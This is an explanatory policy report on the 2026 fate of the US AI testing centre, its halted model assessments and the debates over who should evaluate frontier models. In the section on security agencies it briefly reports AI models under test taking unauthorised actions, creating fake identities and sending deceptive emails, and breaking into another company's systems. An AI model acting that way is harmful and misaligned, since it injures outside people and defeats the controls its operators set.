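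The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a substantial study of Kimi K3. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on average, and the leading American models scored 76.2%. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

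The testers ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards turned off. The public versions have those safeguards turned on, so at least one of the two teams must still have had special access in July.

The assessments stopped after that month. As of 5 December, NIST's list of updates showed no model assessment later than that of Kimi K3, though developers kept releasing models throughout the autumn. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is true of its tests of particular models but not of its work as a whole.

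The centre could still publish work such as the October guidance, which it wrote with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance covers cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or controls without being instructed to do so. The main definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. The advice includes limiting agents' network access, preparing ways to shut them down quickly and resuming work only after a review. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw partly on the centre's experience of testing frontier models securely.

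The December draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. It concerns "uplift", the difference between what people can do with an AI system and what they can do without it. A document like this helps other testers do their work, but a hospital or bank can't learn from it whether a particular new model is safe to use.

The published assessments had also become narrower. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study both and publish "as appropriate". The DeepSeek report of September 2025 had a section on political narratives, while the key findings on GLM-5.2 cover general ability, cyber skills, biology and security. The centre may have stopped running the political tests,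 or it may have run them without publishing the results.

### A second resignation and questions from Congress

Fall resigned in July, three months after his appointment. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) first reported the resignation on 20 July, three days after the GLM-5.2 assessment came out. A Commerce spokesperson said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would continue to oversee the centre and also serve as its acting director.

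The department gave no reason for the resignation. Khanna's letter first says that Fall resigned, then cites public reporting that the White House "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Burns. The evidence that Fall was ousted is much weaker than the evidence that Burns was. Fall could no longer publish his team's reports and may have had his own reasons to leave, so the short time between the two departures doesn't establish a common cause.

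Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, so the centre had a technically trained head, but he was also running the rest of NIST. Khanna, citing press reports, expected the administration to take several more weeks to nominate a permanent director. On 8 November, almost 16 weeks after Fall's resignation, the Associated Press reported that the centre still did not have one.

The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, although Budd had raised the matter in June. Two letters arrived in early August. In one, a group of Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026), led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked the White House to explain how it decides when to limit access to an advanced model. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026) dates the letter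 to 4 August, a week after a deadline for the government to set up a voluntary review process for frontier models.

Khanna's letter to Lutnick on 13 August was more specific to the centre. He asked Lutnick to justify the removal of each director, the deletion of the testing agreements and the block on assessments, and to explain how the department would measure the risks of Chinese models while the centre had no permanent head. He set a deadline of 1 September. None of these letters could compel an answer. In November, the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

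### The second renaming and the line to the White House

The September order on "super intelligence", which led to the centre's change of name that autumn, covers official communications and documents that have no basis in statute. By 30 September, NIST had retitled its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*, and the centre issued its October guidance as CAISSI. This was the centre's third name in less than three years, which probably makes its old reports harder to find, but no source connects the second renaming with lost staff or money.

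The reporting arrangement that the Associated Press described in November may matter more. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not identify. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Formally, the centre was still part of NIST, with Raman as acting director.

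Critics told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the centre could get more attention, and perhaps more money, by being closer to the president. Both are predictions, and the AP's article gives no example of an altered finding.

The reported arrangement is informal, so there is no published order to check and the claim depends on the two former officials. It is plausible given the earlier reports that White House officials had removed a director, deleted an announcement and stopped the assessments. Those reports also suggest that the White House was already intervening, so the arrangement may have changed less than the headlines implied.

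### How many people have left

No source reports a mass dismissal at the centre in either year. Sources do report the loss of leaders, other staff and published findings, and only the departures of other staff can't be dated or counted. The Associated Press says the centre "has experienced departures" and calls it "tiny", but gives no headcount. Transformer's comparison with the UK institute suggests a team of dozens.

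Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department has published staff numbers showing whether the centre grew or shrank. It may have hired enough people after the December 2025 appeal to replace everyone who left, and it could be larger than it was in early 2025. A headcount would show whether it had grown, but not whether the new staff could do the work of the people they replaced.

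## The case for a smaller government role

Officials who want the government to do less about AI have mostly argued against it approving or licensing models. They have said much less against it testing them, and no senior official seems to have set out a full public case for closing the US centre. Anyone assessing that case has to assemble it from statements about other things: the 2025 renaming, the AI Action Plan, two NIST budgets, and remarks by President Trump and David Sacks. Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until spring 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers.

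In its strongest form, the case is roughly that even a testing team with no formal power can slow releases, because officials who learn of a danger will feel pressure to act on it, and that delay reduces America's lead over China. Proponents can also argue that "safety" is vague enough to cover opinions the government has no business policing. On this view, developers know their own models far better than any agency does, so the government should hold them responsible for harm and spend its limited money elsewhere.

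### Delay and the race with China

Trump opens the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Testing might endanger the US lead in AI. In June 2026 Sacks said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. His estimate fits the US centre's finding that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. He thought an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves new medicines, could make the United States lose the race.

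In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, also from June 2026, Dean Ball explained how delaying a model's release does damage. A developer earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of waiting cuts into a short selling period. Ball also thinks that wide release helps safety, because developers can only improve their safeguards by seeing how large numbers of people use a model. He worries, too, that if only a few approved companies get the best models, they will probably be companies that are already powerful. Ball supports government testing and worked on the AI Action Plan in the White House, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as opposition to testing itself.

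Events that month supported the sceptics. Trump's order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for developers to share certain advanced models before release. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick's office ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, which said it had about 90 minutes' warning, couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Ball concluded that the voluntary programme was really a licensing system in which nobody knew how to get a licence.

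It is less clear that this counts against the US centre, which had little part in the decision. Ball had heard that its staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period and could not talk to other agencies. The Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times reported that they were still working, so the order may have been partial or brief. The shortage of technical experts was one reason Ball doubted that the administration could soon write a good safety standard. On this view, cutting the team could lengthen delays, because officials who can't tell how dangerous a model is will find it safest to refuse.

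The length and type of delay matter too. If testing held back every American model by two weeks, the lead would shrink by two weeks, or about 5–8% of Sacks's estimate. Each new release would shrink it further only if waiting also held up work on the next model. An open-ended hold like the one in June could shrink the lead far more. The argument about China is therefore strong against approval without a deadline, but fairly weak against a short test on a fixed schedule.

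### Safety as a cover for censorship

Lutnick presented the June 2025 renaming partly as an end to censorship in the name of national security. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, found the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised both to free innovators from standards and to hold AI systems to national security standards. The two promises are more consistent if Lutnick meant to drop rules about what models may output but keep testing whether they can help someone carry out an attack.

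Sacks described the fear in more detail on a podcast in November 2026, days after the Democrats won Congress. He expected them to create a federal AI department that had to approve every frontier model. He predicted that its regulators would give developers "notes" on disinformation and dissenting opinions and block release until the developers complied, creating "a surveillance and censorship state". Parts of this prediction are based on real proposals. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for an agency that could inspect laboratories and block releases, and senators from both parties were already negotiating a bill to let the government block models it considers unsafe. But neither proposal, as Freedom Bunker describes it, is about speech.

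In his March 2025 essay for Hyperdimensional, Ball gave some of the history behind the suspicion. He argued that the Biden administration had stretched "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms and misinformation to human extinction, so critics could blame safety policy when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Founding Fathers. But Ball thought the centre was the wrong target. He said most of its staff cared about catastrophic risks, and he knew of nothing it had published that he would call "woke".

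He saw more of the problem in NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. The Action Plan tells NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change and diversity. However, *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation.

Little that the centre had done supported the censorship argument for shrinking it in 2025. The argument works better as a warning about what a future government might do with a testing team, and the Trump administration has provided an example. It had the centre measure how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, it asked for $5 million for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Someone in government would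 have to decide what those values are. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* adds that the centre can't issue regulations but that its findings could lead to them.

### How large the risks are

Since at least August 2025, when he criticized "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, Sacks has argued that people exaggerate the dangers. Lichtenberg (2025) presented his view in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* as one in which humans are still in control. By November, Sacks was blaming a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. In June 2026, he compared AI to climate change, as another supposedly imminent catastrophe used to justify government intervention on "very little evidence".

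Trump went further on 14 September 2026, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him by phone that there was too much alarmism. The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson interpreted the claim more narrowly, saying Trump meant that people are not all going to be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

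Johnson's version is easier to defend. A dangerous ability in a test is not the same as harm in the world, and even Ball, who thinks the "science fiction" charge is lazy, accepts that bioterrorism is surprisingly rare and that technology takes time to spread. But the centre spends most of its effort on more ordinary dangers, about which the sceptics concede a lot. Sacks described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon" in the same interview in which he complained of a moral panic. The following month, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

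The White House made a similar concession in 2025, when its *AI Action Plan* acknowledged that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" (quoted in Bullock, 2025, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*). One of the plan's stated aims is to put the US government at the forefront of evaluating those risks. People who find talk of extinction absurd may still want to know which models could break into a bank's computer systems.

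### What developers know

In September 2026, leading AI executives asked for slower development and for government help in achieving it. David Sacks replied that they didn't need permission to slow down. In a post reproduced by Bolt (2026) in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, he acknowledged that he didn't see what they saw in their laboratories, and concluded that they should act on what they knew. "First and foremost, it is on them to make their products safe," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He added that companies that couldn't do so should step aside for others.

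Sacks would enforce this through product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause. The people who know most about a danger would then pay for misjudging it, and no release would have to wait for an official's approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026, so there may soon be some evidence of how well liability works.

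*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that almost 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hatheway uses these figures to argue for more independent testing, but a sceptic could equally use them to argue that a small public team will always be outmatched by developers.

Liability has two weaknesses as a replacement for testing. First, it mostly works after the harm has happened, and some harms could be larger than any company could pay for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a swarm of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Second, a court would need evidence of what a model could do and what its developer knew, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

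Some developers want the centre to be stronger, which is also awkward for this argument. In June 2026 OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, Hindustan Times reported. A company might simply prefer a familiar civilian tester to the intelligence agencies, so this support doesn't prove that the centre is useful, but it does make it harder to claim that developers see government testing as a pointless burden.

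### Scarce public money

The budget argument is the only one of the five that accompanied a formal request for large cuts at NIST. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* proposed spending 17% less on the agency's laboratory programmes than in 2024. NIST justified this by saying that agencies should meet their legal duties "in the most cost-effective manner possible" and concentrate on priorities such as AI and quantum science. It planned to eliminate vacant posts and end its greenhouse gas measurement programme, among others. According to MeriTalk, the administration also gave a more political reason, which was that NIST had funded awards for curricula that advanced a "radical climate agenda".

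Neither reason depends on AI being safe, and NIST lists AI as a priority for continued investment in its own justification. The 2027 request would likewise cut quantum science by 32% and biotechnology by 35% while more than doubling the centre's funding. NIST estimated that the extra money would allow the centre to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and by 2029 twelve instead of five or fewer.

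So far, scarcity has helped the centre at the expense of neighbouring programmes, but a future administration could easily cite scarcity to cut the centre too. NIST justified its quantum and biotechnology cuts in almost identical wording, and neither cut required a finding that the field had become less important.

### From a safety claim to a cut

Critics often run together three claims that people make about AI safety. Each has a different speaker and accompanied a different decision:

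| Claim | Speaker | Decision | Link the speaker drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety was the wrong goal | Lutnick, June 2025 | Renaming the centre and changing its duties | Explicit, but to new aims and not to less testing |
| The risk is low | Trump, September 2026 | Refusing stronger regulation | Explicit for regulation, none for the centre |
| Developers have it under control | Sacks, September 2026 | Opposing government approval of models | Explicit for approval, none for the centre |

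Lutnick came closest to justifying a change at the centre with a claim about safety, but the change was smaller than his language suggested. FedScoop found the centre's main role "more or less the same" after the renaming. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards welcomed the continuation of the centre's core mission.

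The wording in the table is a little unfair to Sacks. He told CBS that the risks "can be managed" and asked why Amodei was acting as if AI were something Anthropic couldn't control. That is mainly a claim that developers are responsible for keeping their models under control, which would be true even if none of them did so.

None of the centre's losses followed from an official finding that AI was safe. The threatened dismissals of early 2025 depended on who was on probation. The halt to public assessments in June 2026 came while security officials were seeking a larger role in testing, so it seems to have resulted from greater concern about the risks.

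Ball, a critic, draws a less direct but more plausible link. He says some officials and their allies spent a year "singing a lullaby" about frontier AI. A draft executive order that leaked in late 2025 called catastrophic risk a "purely speculative suspicion". Officials new to the subject therefore ignored it, and the government was unprepared when Mythos arrived. This would explain why a team stayed small without anyone deciding to cut it. The explanation is hard to verify because neglect leaves less of a record than a dismissal does, and Ball was on the losing side of the argument he describes.

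### When low risk justifies less testing

If an official has good evidence that current models are fairly safe, it can make sense to test less, because tests cost money and most would find nothing. But that evidence is about particular models at a particular time, so it supports less testing only as long as someone would notice if models became less safe. If the government stops measuring altogether and nobody else reliably does it, officials lose their grounds for repeating the original finding as it ages. IFP argues more broadly that lawmakers can't make sound decisions about AI without information.

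The faster models improve, the sooner a finding expires, and models seem to be improving fast, judging by Sacks's own numbers. If Mythos was at the level of a cyber weapon in June 2026 and China was six to nine months behind, a Chinese developer could have something similar between December 2026 and March 2027. He was estimating the overall lead, and the gap in hacking skills may be wider. Still, a reassuring test of Chinese models in June would be weak evidence of what Chinese models could do the following spring.

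Developers would probably notice a dangerous change first, as Sacks could argue. But when developers warned of danger in September, Sacks called the reaction "a panic" and Trump called it a hoax. Either could be right, since companies may have commercial reasons to make their products sound powerful or to want rules that hurt competitors. A government that relies on developers for warnings but doesn't believe them needs another way to check whether the warnings are true.

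The same applies to Sacks's promise on Fox Business, "We're open to evidence". This is a reasonable standard, and much better than regulating on speculation, but someone has to keep collecting the evidence, preferably someone a sceptical official would believe.

### Rarer tests and thresholds

A defender of smaller government can reasonably reply that the government could measure less without stopping altogether. A team could test less often, or run full tests only on models that cross some threshold. Trump's June order already works a little like this, since it covers only certain advanced models.

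Testing less often delays the discovery of dangerous abilities, and the delay can be estimated. If an ability is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, which is six months with yearly tests and six weeks with quarterly ones. Without new money, NIST expects to produce four reports a year, or about one a quarter. That would give worse coverage than testing every model quarterly, since a report on one model provides little information about the others.

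Thresholds can save more work. If 40 notable models came out in a year and a full test took a team a month, testing them all would take 40 months. If a one-day screening test picked out five models that needed the full test, the team would do a little over six months of work instead. That saving depends on the screening test choosing the right five. If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability in the short test, a dangerous model could go without the full test.

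A threshold based on the amount of computing used in training is relatively easy to check, but it would miss a model that reaches the same ability with less computing. A threshold based on ability would catch that model, but someone has to measure the ability first. The government would also need engineers, private test questions and access agreements ready before a model crossed the threshold. Thresholds are therefore a good argument against testing every model thoroughly, and could justify a smaller team than the centre's supporters want, but they don't support closing the centre and hoping to reassemble it when something looks dangerous.

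### How the administration's position moved in 2026

It would be tidy if the administration had begun by dismissing AI risk and ended by paying to measure it. The order of events was messier:

- In April it asked Congress for the increase in the centre's budget, five months before Trump's "hoax" posts.
- In May The New York Times reported that the White House was considering government vetting of new models. Hatheway called this a "meaningful shift" after a year spent dismantling Biden-era safety frameworks.
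- In June Trump signed the order on voluntary sharing, and Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. Sacks, who had warned against an FDA for AI that same week, defended the restriction by saying that "the ball is in Anthropic's court".
- In September Trump called AI risk a hoax, but also boasted that the administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.
- In early November, Reuters reported, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

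Some of the inconsistency arises because different people are speaking. Ball says that most of the officials making decisions by June 2026 had not worked on AI policy a year earlier, and he attributes the change to the models' growing abilities. Election-season politics probably explains some of the language in September.

Trump's underlying position is also fairly consistent. He objects to rules that would bind the president or the industry in advance, but is willing to step in case by case when a particular model looks dangerous. A president who governs this way needs good measurements at least as much as a regulator does, because each decision depends on what officials know about one model at short notice. But he has less reason to want the results published, since a public finding makes it harder to take a decision that contradicts it.

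## The case for moving evaluation to security agencies

Some officials want cyber, intelligence and defence agencies to take over the government's testing of AI models. The main advocates in the Trump administration are Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Both pushed for security to count for more in model evaluation, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. They largely got what they wanted in June 2026, when the president signed an executive order and a national-security memorandum three days apart.

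### What security agencies can offer

The simplest argument is that security agencies are likely to have relevant knowledge that civilian testers lack. Civilian testers can measure how many hacking puzzles a model solves, but the National Security Agency (NSA) is more likely to know what foreign hackers are attempting and where they get stuck. A model that gets them past one of those obstacles may matter more than one that solves more puzzles. A government weapons scientist may also spot a dangerous answer that an outsider would miss, and may not be allowed to explain the danger to anyone without a security clearance.

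Security agencies also have better-protected facilities. Testers often work on unreleased models with the safeguards switched off. These models are worth stealing and can do damage during a test. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that in July 2026, two models that the UK institute was testing for hacking skills took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems after a contractor misconfigured a test and left it connected to the internet.

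A sealed network would probably have prevented both incidents, but it would also rule out tests that need the real internet. Another drawback is that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems could make those systems a target, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns.

The remaining argument is that publishing a model's offensive abilities can help attackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a model that strengthens cyber defences can also make sophisticated attacks easier.

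### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the government published it in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of reviewing frontier models. They have to consult NIST, among others. The process works like this:

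1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities and set a threshold, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. The NSA's director decides.
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners" (not before public release, as news stories often put it).
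4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to improve their defences.

Developers don't have to take part, and the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. A draft from May would have given the government 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, but the NSA's director does not have to consult the secretary or NIST about which models are covered. The US centre's staff may therefore help design the benchmark without a guaranteed say in how the NSA applies it.

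The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. The order doesn't give anyone new responsibility for testing whether models help people make biological or chemical weapons, and its section on frontier models doesn't mention the Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The argument from weapons expertise therefore seems to have had little influence on the order.

The White House said in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It did not plan to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Nolan's sources said the framework covered closed models that are state-of-the-art and present a national-security risk, but that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Officials from several agencies would review each model in a high-security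 environment, and the developer's employees would have limited access during the review.

The framework appears not to cover models with downloadable weights. This makes some sense for Chinese models that are already public, because the government can test them without an agreement. But it also means the framework cannot replace the US centre's published assessments, which in 2026 were all of Chinese models. It would also miss an American open-weight model before release, when a warning would be most useful because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

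### The memorandum of 5 June

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government with a security role. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, but not to the commerce secretary. It gave the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. The White House would review these methods before any publication.

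The US centre's absence from the memorandum is only partly convincing as a sign that the centre is in decline, though the Journal treated it as one. Most of the memorandum concerns AI that the security agencies use themselves, and an army doesn't obviously need a civilian standards agency to check whether its own software is reliable.

The memorandum's passage on protecting American AI companies adds to the overlap. It directs the Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to form partnerships with willing developers, which may include joint red-teaming exercises. The memorandum also calls for high-security computing facilities and an AI test range, if Congress funds them. If the agencies build all this, they will have much of what they need to evaluate commercial models without the US centre.

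### Gold Eagle and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration has set up two other bodies that people sometimes describe as part of the same shift, though neither has the job of evaluating models.

In July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order called for. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several organisations may be scanning the same software at once. Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws, coordinates checking, decides which flaws are most urgent and helps distribute patches. The Treasury hosts it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Its success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find, as GovCIO's *Gold Eagle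 Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* notes. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, describes new state and private schemes that companies could use instead.

Gold Eagle could make it safer to publish evaluations. If a model discovers an unknown flaw during a test, the testers can now send the flaw to Gold Eagle for patching and still report the model's score.

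Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. The task force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its main task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them, according to *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026).

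The force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the 120 days began in mid-October, the report is due in mid-February 2027.

It is unclear what the force could do to a laboratory that ignored the warning. Trump's announcement mentioned no powers, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing giving the force a role in enforcing the voluntary safety accord that six AI companies signed on 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the force's members followed up on the accord by meeting the companies on 3 December, and that the companies agreed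 to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. This plan leaves the checking to the companies and their auditors.

In *The Super Intelligence Force*, a favourable assessment, security consultant Brooks (2026) argues that the country needs institutions that can keep up with several technologies advancing at once. Bringing the relevant officials together seems sensible, but they will still need test results from elsewhere because the force doesn't produce any.

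### How much secrecy is useful

Some parts of an evaluation are much more dangerous to publish than others. Working attack code and usable recipes for pathogens should stay secret. So should most test questions and the exact threshold, because a developer that knew the threshold might aim just below it. A final score reveals much less. For example, Kimi K3's score on July's test of known browser flaws would not help anyone break into a browser.

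Publishing scores can still do harm. If a freely downloadable model turned out to give serious help with biological weapons, announcing this would direct people to a tool that no one can withdraw. The announcement would also warn hospitals and laboratories, so officials would have to weigh that benefit against the risk.

The best recent example in favour of secrecy comes from cryptography. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies did not name the affected systems (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption and to remove several unapproved methods. The operators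 could start improving their defences without anyone publishing an attack.

Outsiders had more trouble deciding how worried to be. The joint statement said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA called them, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Both can be true, because spies can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. But a bank deciding how quickly to replace its encryption has to trust a judgement the agencies reached together with the companies that made the discoveries.

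The secrecy of the August framework is harder to justify. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Knowing how long a review lasts, or who takes part, wouldn't help anyone attack a computer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer of R Street, who worries about too much regulation, complained to Nolan of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more regulation, also objected to the secrecy.

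### Objections to the move

The most serious objection is that outsiders could no longer check the findings. A classified benchmark could easily contain mistakes like those Kirgis and colleagues found in the public airline benchmark, and only people with clearance could find them. The June order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which might help, but the agencies decide what is appropriate. Civilian control doesn't guarantee openness either. The Congressional Research Service points out that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

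A second worry is that a focus on security will crowd out attention to other harms. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of leaders for the Super Intelligence Force framed model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He thought this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center criticized the memorandum for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

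The administration could answer that the FTC's chairman, who is responsible for consumer protection, helps lead the force. The US centre also did little work on discrimination or privacy, which lie outside its main duties. Moving its work would therefore end few existing tests for these harms, though it would probably make new ones less likely.

Moving evaluation to security agencies also creates a conflict of interest, which seems to get too little attention. Under the June memorandum, the security agencies must make the most advanced models available to their own staff "without delay". An agency eager to use a model may not be the best judge of whether the model is too dangerous to release.

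A new evaluator would have to relearn what the US centre already knew. Some officials complained to the Journal that the June order assigned the centre's existing work to a new group. The order also relied on the U.S. Tech Force, a federal programme for hiring technologists, to recruit cyber specialists. The programme had hired only ten people since December, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

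The NSA could build on its own AI Security Center and its place on the US centre's taskforce. But there is little public evidence of how well it can test a frontier model, so it is hard to estimate how much it would have to learn.

### Whether closeness to the president helps

Those who want evaluators closer to Trump hope this will bring prominence and funding. The evidence for prominence is fairly good. Gold Eagle was running within two months of the order that created it, and three cabinet secretaries praised it in the launch announcement. By contrast, the US centre's own announcement was taken offline.

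So far there is less sign of new funding. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. The US centre's allocation had not risen by November either, although the White House had recently brought the centre closer. This prominence could also end quickly, because the current president or a successor could dissolve the Super Intelligence Force without asking Congress.

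### Civilian testers with security advice

Civilian scientists could run the tests while security agencies supply threat information and secure places to work. The US centre, CAISI, already works this way to some extent. It said in May 2026 that its agreements allow classified testing, that evaluators from across government may take part, and that its interagency taskforce regularly gives feedback. This weakens the argument for moving evaluation, because the centre can get most of what the security agencies offer by working with them.

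It is hard to tell how well the arrangement works because most of the results are private. Its clearest failure came in June 2026, when security officials were able to stop the centre from publishing assessments without having to identify any specific dangerous detail.

A better version would let the centre publish by default and let the security agencies withhold specific details if they gave a written reason and set a date to review the decision. Senator Budd asked for something close to this in June, when he requested an NSA role alongside continued publication where possible. This would keep most of the benefit of secrecy, because attackers gain far more from the details than from the scores. Someone would still have to settle disputes between the centre and the agencies, and if that person worked in the White House, the centre could lose in the same way again.

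## The case for a permanent public evaluator

A civilian team must survive the next budget or election if it is to combine its own tests with advice from the security agencies. Supporters of a permanent team want Congress to ensure its survival. They include a former Trump White House adviser, consumer groups, software companies and OpenAI, who disagree about much else, including how far the government should regulate AI.

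### What supporters want and what they stand to gain

In a March 2025 essay for Hyperdimensional, written after the layoff scare, Dean Ball argued that measuring catastrophic risks was plainly a job for government, and that the US centre already had the staff and the agreements with developers to do it. If the administration closed the centre, officials would have to build the same capability elsewhere with little or no interruption. Ball saw no point in that and wanted the centre's funding increased.

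Ball also had a longer-term use in mind. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that updates patient records. The state regulator has told hospitals to do a good job and to write a report explaining how, but neither the regulator nor the hospital knows what a good job looks like. Ball thought a public team that measured how reliable AI systems are could help policymakers describe compliance and help businesses work out how to comply. This would be a new line of work, so it is a more speculative reason to keep the centre.

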